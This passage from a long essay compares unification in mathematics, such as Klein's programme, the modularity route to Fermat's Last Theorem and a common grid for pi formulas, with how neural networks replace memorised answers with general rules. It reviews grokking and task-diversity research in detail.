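The theorem about medians is ancient, and much of the programme's early work organised existing knowledge. Klein's pamphlet seems to have had few readers until translations began to appear around 1890. A major application came in 1908, when Hermann Minkowski recast Einstein's special relativity as the geometry of a four-dimensional space. Klein recognised this as another geometry with its own group. Minkowski's version became part of the groundwork for general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

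Klein's idea didn't fit all of geometry. In 1854, Bernhard Riemann had described spaces whose curvature varies from place to place, and most of these have no symmetries for a group to describe. Élie Cartan didn't extend Klein's idea to cover them until the 1920s. From about 1890, mathematicians spent a generation studying curves and surfaces by the properties that survive projective transformations, but they didn't produce a comprehensive theory.

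### From elliptic curves to Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. The first successful proof relied on a link between two subjects with no obvious connection to the theorem or to each other.

One is the study of elliptic curves, a family of equations that includes y² + y = x³ − x². Number theorists study such an equation by counting its solutions modulo a prime p, with x and y running from 0 to p − 1. All four possible pairs are solutions modulo 2, and nine of the 49 pairs are solutions modulo 7.

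The other is the study of modular forms, which are functions with an extraordinary amount of symmetry. One of them comes from multiplying out an infinite product:

q × (1 − q)²(1 − q²)²(1 − q³)² … × (1 − q¹¹)²(1 − q²²)²(1 − q³³)² …

The result begins q − 2q² − q³ + 2q⁴ + q⁵ + 2q⁶ − 2q⁷. The numbers in front of the powers of q, called coefficients, predict the counts for the equation.

| Prime p | Solutions of y² + y = x³ − x² modulo p | p minus the number of solutions | Coefficient of q to the power p |
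|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | −2 | −2 |
| 3 | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | −2 | −2 |
| 13 | 9 | 4 | 4 |

The last two columns agree for every prime. In the 1950s Yutaka Taniyama and Goro Shimura conjectured that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients has a matching modular form. Starting in 1967, Robert Langlands proposed a much larger set of links between number theory and functions like modular forms. The match between elliptic curves and modular forms is a special case.

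In the mid-1980s Gerhard Frey suggested how to use the conjecture on Fermat's problem. If aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ had a solution, the numbers in it would define a strange elliptic curve, y² = x(x − aⁿ)(x + bⁿ). Kenneth Ribet proved in 1986 that if this curve had a matching modular form, a modular form of a particular simple type would also have to exist. There are no forms of that type, so the curve could have no match. In 1994 Andrew Wiles, with help from Richard Taylor, completed a proof that a large class of elliptic curves do have matches, and Frey's curve would belong to that class. The curve therefore cannot exist, and Fermat's equation has no solution.

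How long the unification took to produce a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem depends on when one dates the unification. Wiles's proof came 39 years after the first version of the conjecture in 1955, and 27 years after Langlands's proposals. But a conjecture is only a suspected link. If the two subjects were joined only when Wiles proved the link, Fermat's Last Theorem followed immediately, because Ribet had shown eight years earlier that the conjecture implied it.

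Mathematicians gained a reliable way to translate between elliptic curves and modular forms, which lets them answer a question about curves by looking at a list of forms. This also isn't a full merger, because the two are still separate subjects with their own methods.

### A common language and a chain of implications

Set theory unified more of mathematics than any of these. Ernst Zermelo published axioms for it in 1908, and by the 1930s mathematicians knew how to define almost everything they studied as a set. Zero can be the empty set, 1 the set that contains only 0, and 2 the set that contains 0 and 1. A point in the plane is a pair of numbers, and a pair has a standard definition as a set. Curves, groups and functions can then be defined as sets too.

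The common foundation in set theory was not followed by a comparable burst of new theorems about numbers or curves. Defining 2 as a set, for example, gives number theorists no new way to find primes. Set theory did produce important results. In 1874, Georg Cantor compared infinite sets to give a new proof that some numbers solve no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen later proved that the usual axioms cannot settle how many sizes of infinity lie between the whole numbers and the real numbers. But Cantor's proof came before the common foundation, and Gödel and Cohen's results concern the limits of the axioms.

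A likely reason is that almost anything can be written in the language of sets, including subjects that have nothing else in common. Kitcher requires that patterns restrict what can fill their blanks in order to exclude this kind of unity. Neural networks have the same kind of unity, because all of a model's skills are stored in weights and run through the same layers, so they share a language from the first step of training. That alone is no reason to expect one skill to help another.

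One proof can also solve several mathematical problems when one problem implies the others. In 1991 Christopher Sogge proposed the local smoothing conjecture, which holds that waves cannot stay extremely focused, so over a stretch of time they are on average much less concentrated than at their most concentrated instant. Analysts had known for decades that a proof would settle two other famous problems. One is Elias Stein's restriction conjecture, about how strongly certain combinations of waves can concentrate. The other is the Kakeya conjecture, which holds that a shape containing a line segment of length one in every direction must have the full dimension of the space around it, even if the shape has zero volume.

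On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved local smoothing in every dimension, which also proved the other two conjectures. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl had proved the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions the year before. *王的猜想，被AI一夜通关* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, points out that their theorem is now a special case of the models' result.

The three conjectures were settled together because each implies the next and the models proved the first. The new proof relies on a newly invented auxiliary equation for waves. The logical link between the conjectures doesn't require this proof to absorb or replace the geometric argument that Wang and Zahl used, so their method isn't necessarily a special case of the AI's. A language model could likewise improve on several kinds of test question at once by learning one powerful skill, while its old circuits for those questions stayed in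 place.

### Formulas for pi

The Ramanujan Machine project at the Technion in Israel, which uses computers to search for formulas for mathematical constants, has produced a rare quantified example of unification. Mathematicians have published hundreds of formulas for pi over the centuries, often without noticing how they relate. For example, a formula that L. J. Lange published in 1999 turned out to be one that Lord Brouncker had derived in 1656.

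Some relations between formulas are simple once someone points them out. The Ramanujan Machine website gives a pair of infinite sums that both equal pi. The first starts with 3.3333 and −0.2190, which add up to 3.1143. The second starts with 3.1143, and each of its later terms is also the sum of two neighbouring terms of the first. Most pairs of formulas take much more work to match.

In *From Euler to AI*, Raz, Shalyt and colleagues (2025) used language models to search 455,050 papers for formulas that calculate pi. After numerical checks, they had 385 different formulas. They converted each into the simplest rule that generates its successive approximations, which gave 153 distinct rules. An algebraic program that did not use a language model then looked for exact transformations between the rules.

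The researchers proved that 360 of the formulas, or 94%, are each related to at least one other. The stronger result is that 166 formulas, or 43%, come from a single mathematical object. These include formulas by Euler and Gauss, as well as some that computers discovered recently.

The object is a three-dimensional grid. Each step between neighbouring points has a matrix, a small table of numbers, and multiplying the matrices along any route between two points gives the same result. Multiplying them along a fixed direction produces a sequence of fractions that approaches a value involving pi, and each direction gives its own formula. The three matrices, a starting point and a direction are enough to recover any of the 166 formulas, much as a model that can add modulo 6 needs only a list of exponents to multiply modulo 7.

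Raz and colleagues also used the grid to generate a sample of 1,693 formulas that nobody had collected. Per unit of distance walked through the grid, the best of these converged on pi twice as fast as the best published formula that the grid covers. This is progress by one measure, but record calculations of pi rely on the Chudnovsky algorithm, which derives from one of Ramanujan's formulas.

*Algorithm-assisted discovery of an intrinsic order among mathematical constants* (2023) describes how the group found grids of this type by generalising from hundreds of separate formulas that its software had already produced, beginning with formulas for the constant e. The group needed many unconnected formulas before it could see what they shared.

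### How far the comparison with networks holds

Compression is the effect of unification that carries over best from mathematics to neural networks. The group concept replaced separate proofs about numbers and shuffles with one, and the pi grid replaced a long list with a short recipe. A network that merged its skills would similarly need to store less. Mathematics is even under a similar pressure to compress, because students have only a few years to learn it, so teachers prefer one general theorem to a dozen special ones.

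The movement of tools from one field to another also has a parallel in AI models, and it explains why some unifications added much more than others. Coordinates brought the concept of degree into geometry, which had nothing like it. Modular forms brought complete lists to a question about elliptic curves. Where neither field had a tool that the other lacked, as with the theorem about repeated multiplication and repeated shuffles, unification mostly reduced duplication. The same would be true for a network that merged two skills it had already mastered.

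Mathematicians keep their old methods after a unification. Geometers can still prove theorems in Euclid's style when coordinates are clumsy for a problem. But a network that replaces its separate circuits may have nothing to fall back on, so a faulty merger could damage skills that used to work.

Mathematicians also have to learn about a unification before they can use it. Galois's main papers were published fourteen years after his death. Cayley's readers had little reason to change how they worked, and Klein's pamphlet went untranslated for nearly two decades. Networks don't have this delay. If a training step improves a circuit that five skills use, all five use the improved version on the next question.

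Events in 2026 suggest that much of the historical delay came from human limits. According to Quanta Magazine, Anthropic's AI agents took 11 days in September to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable code. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had been leading a multi-year human project to do the same. By November Anthropic had cut the time to 30 hours. Translating a known proof is much easier than noticing what a new idea is good for, but the result shows how quickly work can go when it doesn't have to pass through a community of readers.

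The gap between having a result and understanding it has become easier to see for the same reason. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which announced the local smoothing proof, calls its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and describes groups of experts whose job is to make sense of such results. Geoff Brumfiel (2026) reported in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* that mathematicians had learned little from OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that mathematicians could do many new things with the ideas in 372 AI-written papers from OpenAI, if and when they understood them.

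Some of the delay came from mathematics that was still missing. Wantzel's proof needed facts about equations that nobody knew in 1637, as well as coordinates, so it would have had to wait however quickly Descartes's book had spread. Wiles's theorem settled Fermat's problem only in combination with Ribet's. A network could face a similar delay. It might form a shared circuit but get no visible benefit until it had learned another skill that the circuit has to be combined with.

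The sample is also heavily biased toward successes. Historians remember Descartes and Galois because their unifications worked. The generation of work on projective curves and surfaces is much less famous, and nobody has counted the proposed links between fields that led nowhere. AI Impacts' list of technologies has a similar bias. The history of mathematics can therefore show that unification sometimes produces very large gains, but not how often.

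### Size and speed

The delays below run from each unification to one well-known result that made use of it.

| Unification | Later result | Years between |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates, 1637 | Proof that straightedge and compass cannot double a cube, 1837 | 200 |
| Abstract groups, 1854 | Otto Hölder's list of indivisible groups with up to 200 items, 1892 | 38 |
| Klein's programme, 1872 | Minkowski's geometry of special relativity, 1908 | 36 |
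| Conjectured link between elliptic curves and modular forms, 1955 | Fermat's Last Theorem, 1994 | 39 |
| Grid for pi, 2023 | Common source for 166 formulas, 2025 | 2 |

These numbers depend heavily on which result one picks. Descartes's work on the problem of Pappus would give a delay of zero, and the full list of indivisible finite groups would give about 130 years. No choice gives a typical delay that one could apply to AI. The table does show that decades can pass before it becomes clear that a unification is enormously valuable.

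Some gains that looked sudden followed long preparation. Fermat's Last Theorem was proved when Wiles closed the last gap in his argument, and the Kakeya conjecture was settled in all remaining dimensions on a single day in October 2026. A count of famous problems solved would jump on both dates. But Ribet had proved his half of the argument for Fermat eight years before Wiles finished, and analysts had worked out the implications of local smoothing long before anyone could prove it. Each jump came from adding the last missing piece, and would have looked the same whether or not that piece unified anything.

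This history is good evidence that a shared method can reach results that separate methods could not, but hardly any evidence that a network would do so quickly. The delays in mathematics came partly from human institutions, which networks don't have, and partly from gaps in knowledge that networks might well share. Researchers have to watch a network train to learn how fast a general method can replace separate ones inside it.

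## Grokking, or one rule in place of memorised answers

The closest observations of one method replacing many stored answers come from small networks that learn arithmetic. Power and colleagues at OpenAI reported the effect in 2022 and named it grokking. They trained a network on part of an operation table and tested whether it could fill in the rest. In their division run, the network memorised the half of the table it was trained on within a thousand training steps but took about a million to generalise.

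For much of the delay, between about step 100 and step 100,000, the network's loss on unseen cases rose as it assigned higher probability to wrong answers. Anyone who stopped the run at that point would have had good reason to think the network could not learn to divide.

The delay depends heavily on how much of the table the network is trained on. Power and colleagues also trained networks to combine permutations, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. When the training data covered around 25 to 30% of that table, each percentage point removed raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% makes the wait five to eight times as long.

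### Adding by turning round a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what replaces the memorised answers. They trained a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the networks behind language models, on 30% of the 12,769 sums modulo 113. It generalised after about 10,000 passes through its training set. They then analysed the trained network and found that it adds by rotation.

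A circle suits modular addition because both wrap round. With a modulus of 7, the numbers 0 to 6 sit at seven evenly spaced points, about 51.4 degrees apart. The same method would add 5 and 4 like this:

1. Look up where each number sits. The number 5 is at 257 degrees and 4 is at 206 degrees. The network stores each position as a cosine and a sine, which are −0.223 and −0.975 for 5, and −0.901 and −0.434 for 4.
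2. Add the angles. The network has no angles to add, only cosines and sines, so it uses two identities from school trigonometry: cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. The first gives 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223. The second gives 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975. These are the coordinates of the point at 103 degrees.
3. Compare that point with every possible answer. Each answer's score is the cosine of the angle between the two. The number 2 sits at 103 degrees, so it gets the highest possible score, 1.

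With one circle, the right answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbours. The network therefore uses several circles, with the numbers going round each at a different speed, and adds up the scores. Each circle's scores form a wave, and the waves all peak together only at the right answer.

| Possible answer to 5 + 4 modulo 7 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
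| Score when the numbers go round once | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score when they go round twice | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

The extra circles matter much more with a modulus of 113, where a single wave gives the right answer a score of 1 and the closest wrong answers 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five waves, on which the numbers go round the circle 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times. On the first wave, the closest wrong answers are the ones eight too high or eight too low, but these score −0.99 on the second. If all five waves count equally, the right answer totals 5 and these wrong answers about 1.4 each.

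This account is better supported than most claims about the inside of a neural network. The researchers tested it by removing parts of the network's output. When they removed the five waves, performance fell to chance. When they kept the waves and removed nearly everything else, the loss dropped by 70%, so the rest had been noise. They also replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons in the main layer with simple formulas in sines and cosines, and accuracy did not change.

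### Why the rule comes second

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, by Vikrant Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, gives what is probably the best-supported explanation of the delay. A network gives every possible answer a score and picks the highest. Even after the network gets all the training answers right, the prediction loss still rewards higher scores for those answers, while weight decay penalises the larger weights that usually produce them. Training therefore gradually favours a circuit that gets high scores from small weights over one that needs large weights for the same scores.

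Memorising takes more weight for each case added to the training set, while the rule takes the same weight for ten thousand sums as for one thousand. The network still memorises first, because it learns to do that faster than it learns the rule. Afterwards it can reduce its total loss by strengthening the rule and letting the memorised answers fade.

Varma and colleagues measured how large a network's weights had to be to memorise answers or to use the rule in addition modulo 113. They forced some networks to memorise by giving them random answers to learn. As the training set grew, these networks needed larger weights to produce the same scores, but networks that had learned the rule did not.

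Their explanation also predicted that memorising is more efficient below a critical amount of data, so a network that has already found the rule should lose it if training continues on too few sums. In the first test of this prediction, networks that had every sum right were trained further on only a small subset, and they went back to getting almost all the other sums wrong. The switch came at the same subset size regardless of the strength of weight decay, as the theory requires. Near the critical size the two circuits should be about equally efficient, and at least 6 of 200 runs there ended with middling accuracy (83% in one case).

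So a network can undo this kind of unification. It keeps the rule only while its training data make the rule worth keeping.

Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, point out that it is unclear whether small weights lead a network to the rule or the rule lets it manage with small weights, and they find some truth in both. An update of a given size changes small weights proportionally more than large ones, so shrinking the weights may make it easier for a network to revise what it has learned. The researchers could set off grokking at any point in training by fixing the overall size of the weights and raising the learning rate again. If they are right, weight decay works partly by keeping the network changeable and not only by favouring the circuit that can work with smaller weights.

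Grokking also depends on the size of the model. *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking* (2026) describes work by Song and Ye in which the time to memorise and the time to generalise both depend on the number of weights, and grokking appears near the size at which the two times are equal.

None of this explains why the rule is slower to learn in the first place, which Varma and colleagues list as an open puzzle.

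### What goes on during the delay

Once Nanda and colleagues knew which five waves the finished network used, they looked for them in earlier checkpoints using two measures. The first, the loss when only those five waves are kept in the output, falls as the rule forms. The second, the loss on training cases when only those waves are removed, rises as the network comes to depend on the rule even for sums it has memorised.

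| Passes through the training set | What the two measures show | Results on unseen sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | The network memorises and makes no use of the five waves | Poor |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The rule forms and gradually takes over the training cases | Still poor |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Weight decay clears out the memorised answers | Sudden improvement |

The rule was therefore in place well before test results improved. This is possible because accuracy depends only on which answer scores highest. Suppose that on an unseen sum the rule gives the right answer 5 points, while what remains of the memorisation gives a wrong answer 8. If the right answer's score rises by one point every thousand steps and the wrong answer's score falls by one, the network is wrong for 1,500 steps and right from then on, even though both scores change at a constant rate. Because all the unseen sums rely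 on the same rule, many of them change from wrong to right at about the same time.

The fourth premise of the argument about mergers is that the replacement is fast. In this network, the circuit changed slowly and only the resulting rise in accuracy was sudden. The difference hardly matters to someone who relies on test scores, but someone who can inspect the network's internals might get a warning.

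In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) looked for the same gradual progress without using any knowledge of the rule. They divided each network into its last layer, which produces the answer, and the earlier layers, which build the representation. They judged each representation by the smallest number of randomly chosen dimensions in which cases with different answers still separate cleanly. They tested modular addition, permutations and a task about odd and even counts, with three runs of each network.

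The representation improved throughout training. Depending on the task and the type of network, about 5% to 50% of its improvement on unseen cases came before accuracy on those cases began to rise, so early warning would be much better on some tasks than on others. Updates to the last layer initially favoured the training cases, but this bias faded as the network generalised.

A bigger problem with using such measures as a warning is that researchers typically derive them from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models. Nobody could have known in advance which five waves to track, because another run may settle on different ones. Nanda and colleagues say they cannot predict when the jump will come.

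Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) solved part of this problem in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*. They worked with the permutations of five objects and trained networks on 40% of the table. Each permutation is given to the network as a point in a 120-dimensional space, with one dimension for each permutation. Before training, they calculated from the symmetry of the task alone that the rule needs only 16 of these dimensions, and that two particular sets of 16 would work equally well. They hypothesised that the network spends the delay searching for one of these sets.

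Twenty networks trained without constraints memorised their training cases within 400 steps but generalised only after a median of 64,050. Networks confined to the right 16 dimensions from the start generalised after 150 steps, before they had memorised the training set. The researchers also restricted the network's information about each permutation to whether it was even or odd. No network then got more than one answer in sixty right, which the researchers proved was the maximum possible. In the unconstrained runs, the share of each network's input representation that lay in the right dimensions rose from about 13% to a median of about 90%.

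This suggests an answer to the puzzle Varma and colleagues left open, at least for tasks of this kind. Once training is searching in the right place, learning the rule is easier than memorising the answers.

But the calculation doesn't predict how long a network will take to reach its end point. All twenty networks started with about the same 13%, and the fastest took 27,600 steps while the slowest took 160,500. The calculation also requires the full operation table, so only someone who already knows the rule can do it. Nobody has a comparable table for most of what a language model learns.

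### How reliably the rule appears

Most early studies of grokking described a handful of runs. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, counted how often a rule appears, using a language model small enough (11,856 weights) to retrain quickly. A run counted as a success if the model reached 70% on unseen cases.

Success depended sharply on the share of possible questions in the training set. On the task (a × b + c × d) modulo 10, which has 10,000 possible questions, none of five runs succeeded with 10% of the questions, three did with 20%, and all five did with 40%. Modulo 7, where there are fewer possible answers, the change came between 5% and 10%. In Ootani's earlier test of the modulo 10 task, all ten runs failed with about 8% of the questions. The model needed more examples, although the failures had looked like a limit on what such a small model could do.

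Weight decay also had to be in the right range. On addition modulo 10, the success rate was 20% without weight decay, 27% at a strength of 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and 0% at 1. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) likewise describes weight decay as a threshold that determines whether the circular structure forms.

Even rounding errors could decide whether a run succeeded. Splitting the same calculation over four processor threads instead of one changes only the order in which the computer adds numbers. In 300 pairs of otherwise identical runs, this turned 28 failures into successes and 21 successes into failures, so the overall success rate hardly changed.

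Ootani's results give more evidence about whether a rule appears than about how it replaces memorised answers. Accuracy on unseen cases followed training accuracy quite closely in these runs, without the long gap Power and colleagues saw. The model also did not arrange its digits on a neat circle, so it may have used a different method from the one Nanda and colleagues found.

Larger networks with a proper delay are just as erratic. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Shalima Binta Manir and Anamika Paul Rupa trained five copies of a two-layer network on 20% of the sums modulo 97, changing only the random starting point. Four copies generalised, after delays of 20,000, 26,000, 32,000 and 210,000 steps, and the fifth had not done so when training stopped at step 400,000. A four-layer version did not generalise in any of five runs, but it did in all five when they used a wider network,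 a higher learning rate and weaker weight decay.

Coverage can also produce a large gain without a merger. Ootani trained one model on 160 examples of the modulo 10 task, 1.6% of the possible questions, and it failed in all ten runs. Two models used in sequence, one trained on 80 multiplications and the other on 80 additions, succeeded in all ten. Each had been trained on 80% of the possible cases for its step. This is composition, and much of it was recall. In one run the pair was right 97% of the time when the final addition was in the adding model's training data, and 10% of the time when it was not.

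### Late jumps without a new rule

A late jump in accuracy does not prove that a rule has replaced memorised answers. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tasks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression, which fits a straight line to data and has no circuits that could take over from one another.

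Chou and colleagues re-examined one of the image cases, in which a network learned to read handwritten digits. Liu and colleagues had started the network with weights more than four times the normal size and trained it on 1,000 of the 60,000 available images. It ended at about 80% accuracy, while an older standard method gets close to 98%. The network's representation of the digits got worse during the delay, and the delay disappeared with normal training. The jump in this case looks more like recovery from a bad start than a discovery.

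For this reason the case for a real replacement rests on arithmetic and similar tasks, where researchers can identify the rule inside the network.

### Does the network become simpler?

If grokking is a kind of unification, the network should end up with a shorter description. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, using a 48-layer transformer, much larger than usual, that learned arithmetic modulo 97. They sorted each layer's weights into four bands by value, cut the resulting grid into small blocks, and estimated the length of the shortest program that could generate each block. The total length stayed high while the network memorised. It dropped sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, when the network began to generalise and its representations of the numbers contracted into a ring.

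The finished network also relied on fewer of its parts. Skipping the attention components (the parts that bring in information from earlier in the input) in any of the sixteen middle layers had almost no effect on accuracy, while skipping them in the early or late layers ruined it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that grokking comes from the network becoming simpler.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) qualifies that conclusion by showing that a network can find the rule without shrinking. The researchers trained networks on addition modulo 31 with different learning rules, which determine how each weight changes. Every learning rule that led to grokking produced the same circular method. With the most common learning rule, the work was concentrated in the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first layer. When the researchers gave every neuron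 a learning signal of equal strength, the work spread over the equivalent of about 254, and accuracy on unseen sums was 97.6% instead of 99.8%.

With the common learning rule, this concentration of the work onto fewer neurons happened during the delay, just before the network generalised. The other network generalised without it, so using fewer neurons is not essential, though someone who saw only the first network might well have taken it for the cause. A more regular pattern in the weights may still be essential, as Zhang and colleagues think.

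The learning rule also determined whether networks found a rule for addition. With three well-known alternatives to standard training, networks memorised their training sums but still got almost every unseen sum wrong after 15,000 passes through the data.

### Many answers, one skill

Grokking shows one skill forming from many memorised cases, which is a weaker result than the merging of two skills that a network already has. In the arithmetic cases, it meets most of the definition of unification, because a single structure replaced thousands of separate solutions and training removed most of the old ones. But those solutions were answers to individual questions, and a network that has memorised 3,800 sums and gets all the others wrong doesn't yet have the skill of adding.

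The standard explanation of grokking does not easily extend to that stronger case. Storing two correct rules takes no more capacity as the number of cases grows, so more data would not push a network to combine them.

The jump may be less sharp elsewhere too. Varma and colleagues point out that their account depends on there being no intermediate method between memorising and the full rule. In ordinary language, a model can choose among many partly effective methods that it learns at different speeds, and moving from one to the next could look like steady progress.

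Sager and colleagues came closest to testing a second skill. They took networks that had grokked addition and trained them on subtraction, which can use the same circles. The network with its work concentrated in fewer neurons learned subtraction in 640 passes through the data, compared with 1,410 for a new network. The network with evenly spread work took 1,540 passes, so it gained nothing from knowing addition. When the researchers first removed the neurons that the concentrated network hardly used for addition, its time nearly doubled. Those spare neurons accounted for about two thirds of its advantage over the evenly spread network. Both networks learned multiplication more slowly than a new one, because multiplication modulo 31 matches addition modulo 30 and the circles they had learned were the wrong size.

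## How many learned tasks give way to one general method

In grokking, a rule replaces stored answers to a single task. To study something closer to a merger of skills, researchers have trained networks on families of related tasks and varied the number of tasks in each family. A network can either remember every task separately or learn one method that works for all of them. The networks learn from examples in the prompt, so researchers can also give them tasks outside the training set, which a network should not be able to solve from remembered tasks alone.

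### Remembering a task or working it out

Most later work builds on an experiment in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023). Each task has eight hidden coefficients. Each input is a list of eight numbers, and its output is the sum of each number times its coefficient, plus random noise. The prompt contains up to 16 inputs with outputs from the same task, and a transformer has to predict each output from the examples before it. The researchers trained it on a fixed set of up to about a million randomly drawn tasks, with fresh inputs and noise in every prompt.

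If a network will only ever meet its M training tasks, its best strategy is to estimate the coefficients as a weighted average of the ones it remembers:

ŵ = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … + p_M w_M, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²)

Here wᵢ is the list of coefficients for task i, Eᵢ is task i's total squared error on the examples so far, and σ² is the variance of the noise (0.25 in these experiments). The shares p add up to 1, and after a few examples one remembered task usually has a share close to 1.

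If a network could meet any task at all, its best strategy is ridge regression:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

X holds the example inputs, one per row, y holds their outputs, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The formula is ordinary line-fitting with the term σ²I added, which pulls the estimate towards zero and limits how much a few noisy examples can distort it. The training tasks do not appear in the formula.

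Ridge regression with a single coefficient multiplies each input by its output, adds up the products, and divides the total by the sum of the squared inputs plus σ². Suppose a network has memorized two tasks, with slopes −1 and 3, and is given two examples.

| True slope | Examples (input, output) | Estimate from remembered tasks | Ridge estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, a training task | (1, 3.1) and (2, 5.9) | 3.00 | 2.84 |
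| 2, a new task | (1, 2.1) and (2, 3.9) | 3.00 | 1.89 |

Memory gives the better estimate for the slope it contains. For the new slope, it gives the wrong answer, 3, with high confidence, and more examples would only increase that confidence.

### Where the threshold lies

Raventós and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer for 500,000 steps, with 256 prompts per step. With up to about 64 training tasks, it did almost exactly as well as the average over remembered tasks, so it failed on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions moved closer to those of ridge regression. It then did much better on new tasks than memory would allow, but slightly worse on its training tasks. This is surprising because the loss covered only the training tasks, so remembering them would always have given a lower loss.

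The change was gradual as the number of tasks rose, and a threshold appeared only when Raventós and colleagues increased the training data. They doubled and then quadrupled the number of prompts per step while keeping the same tasks. With between 2¹⁰ (1,024) and 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks, the extra data moved the network's predictions away from ridge regression. From 2¹⁵ (32,768) tasks upwards, it moved them closer. The task diversity threshold therefore lies between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks. Doubling the number of training steps gave the same threshold. The researchers infer that with unlimited data per task, the change would become abrupt.

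Stronger weight decay consistently lowered the threshold but also made the predictions worse. A network with four layers and half the width had a threshold between 2¹¹ and 2¹². Making this small network deeper or wider raised the threshold, but widening the larger network made no difference. This fits the suspicion that a model with plenty of weights is under less pressure to replace its separate solutions with a general one.

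Two results suggest that the network could handle new tasks that did not closely resemble any it had trained on. The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of coefficients doubled, from about 2¹⁴ tasks with eight coefficients to 2¹⁶ with 32, while the number of tasks needed to cover the space grows exponentially with the number of coefficients. The researchers also compared the network with a method that memorized the training tasks and let each one stand for a range of similar tasks. Even with the best possible width for that range, the method did worse on new tasks than the network.

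### The same change in arithmetic and images

In *Learning to grok*, He, Doshi and colleagues (2024) used functions of the form ax + by modulo 29. Each choice of a and b is a separate task, for 841 in total. The prompt contains up to 32 worked examples but not the values of a or b. The researchers held back some of the tasks and some of the pairs (x, y) from training, and found that a six-layer network could end up in any of four phases.

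| Phase | Trained tasks, familiar pairs | Trained tasks, new pairs | New tasks, familiar pairs | New tasks, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorises the training set | Solved | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Generalises within trained tasks | Solved | Solved | Failed | Failed |
| Handles new tasks on familiar pairs only | Solved | Failed | Solved | Failed |
| Generalises fully | Solved | Solved | Solved | Solved |

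Whether the network could solve new tasks depended mostly on how many tasks it was trained on, and it began to succeed at about 256, or 30% of the total. As this ability appeared, accuracy on the trained tasks got worse. He and colleagues explain this as a change of method. With few training tasks, the network picks the right one from a memorised list, but with too many to store, it has to work out the task from the prompt.

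They also identified two methods that the networks use for new tasks. Suppose the hidden task is 4x + 5y modulo 29, and the prompt shows that (2, 3) gives 23 and (1, 2) gives 14. The first method scales a single example. The pair (4, 6) is twice (2, 3), so its answer is twice 23, which is 46, or 17 modulo 29. The second method combines examples. The pair (3, 5) is the sum of the two examples and not a multiple of either, so its answer is 23 + 14 = 37, or 8 modulo 29. A two-layer network could do little more than scale single examples. A four-layer network switched to combining examples once the prompt contained about ten of them.

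Both methods require multiplication modulo 29. Inside the networks, He and colleagues found the numbers 1 to 28 on circles, ordered by their logarithms, the powers to which 27 must be raised to give each number modulo 29. Multiplying numbers modulo 29 then amounts to adding their logarithms modulo 28, as with the powers of 3 in the example modulo 7. Networks trained on fewer tasks had much less regular patterns.

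The researchers chose training tasks in structured sets of four and gave every task an equal share of each batch, because networks trained on randomly drawn batches could not learn any of the tasks. Their map of the phases uses the best of three runs, each stopped at its best point, so it shows what such networks can achieve but gives little evidence of how reliably they achieve it.

For *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) made thousands of tasks from one collection of handwritten digits. Each task scrambled the images in its own way and shuffled the labels, so that in one task every 3 might be labelled 7. When trained on few tasks, the network memorised them and gained nothing from examples in the prompt. With more tasks, it used the examples to identify which training task it was facing. With thousands, it learned new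 tasks from the examples, including tasks made from pictures of clothes. After 99 examples, a network trained on digits correctly labelled 74% of digits and 62% of clothes, but only 19% of small colour photographs, where guessing would get 10%.

Kirsch and colleagues then trained 32 networks at each of several task counts near the last of these changes. Almost all the runs fell into two clusters: networks that had memorised or could only identify trained tasks, and networks with a general method. Some runs began to reach the general cluster at around 6,000 tasks, and all of them did at higher counts. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar split across model sizes. In both studies, averaging over the runs would hide the split.

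### An exact calculation

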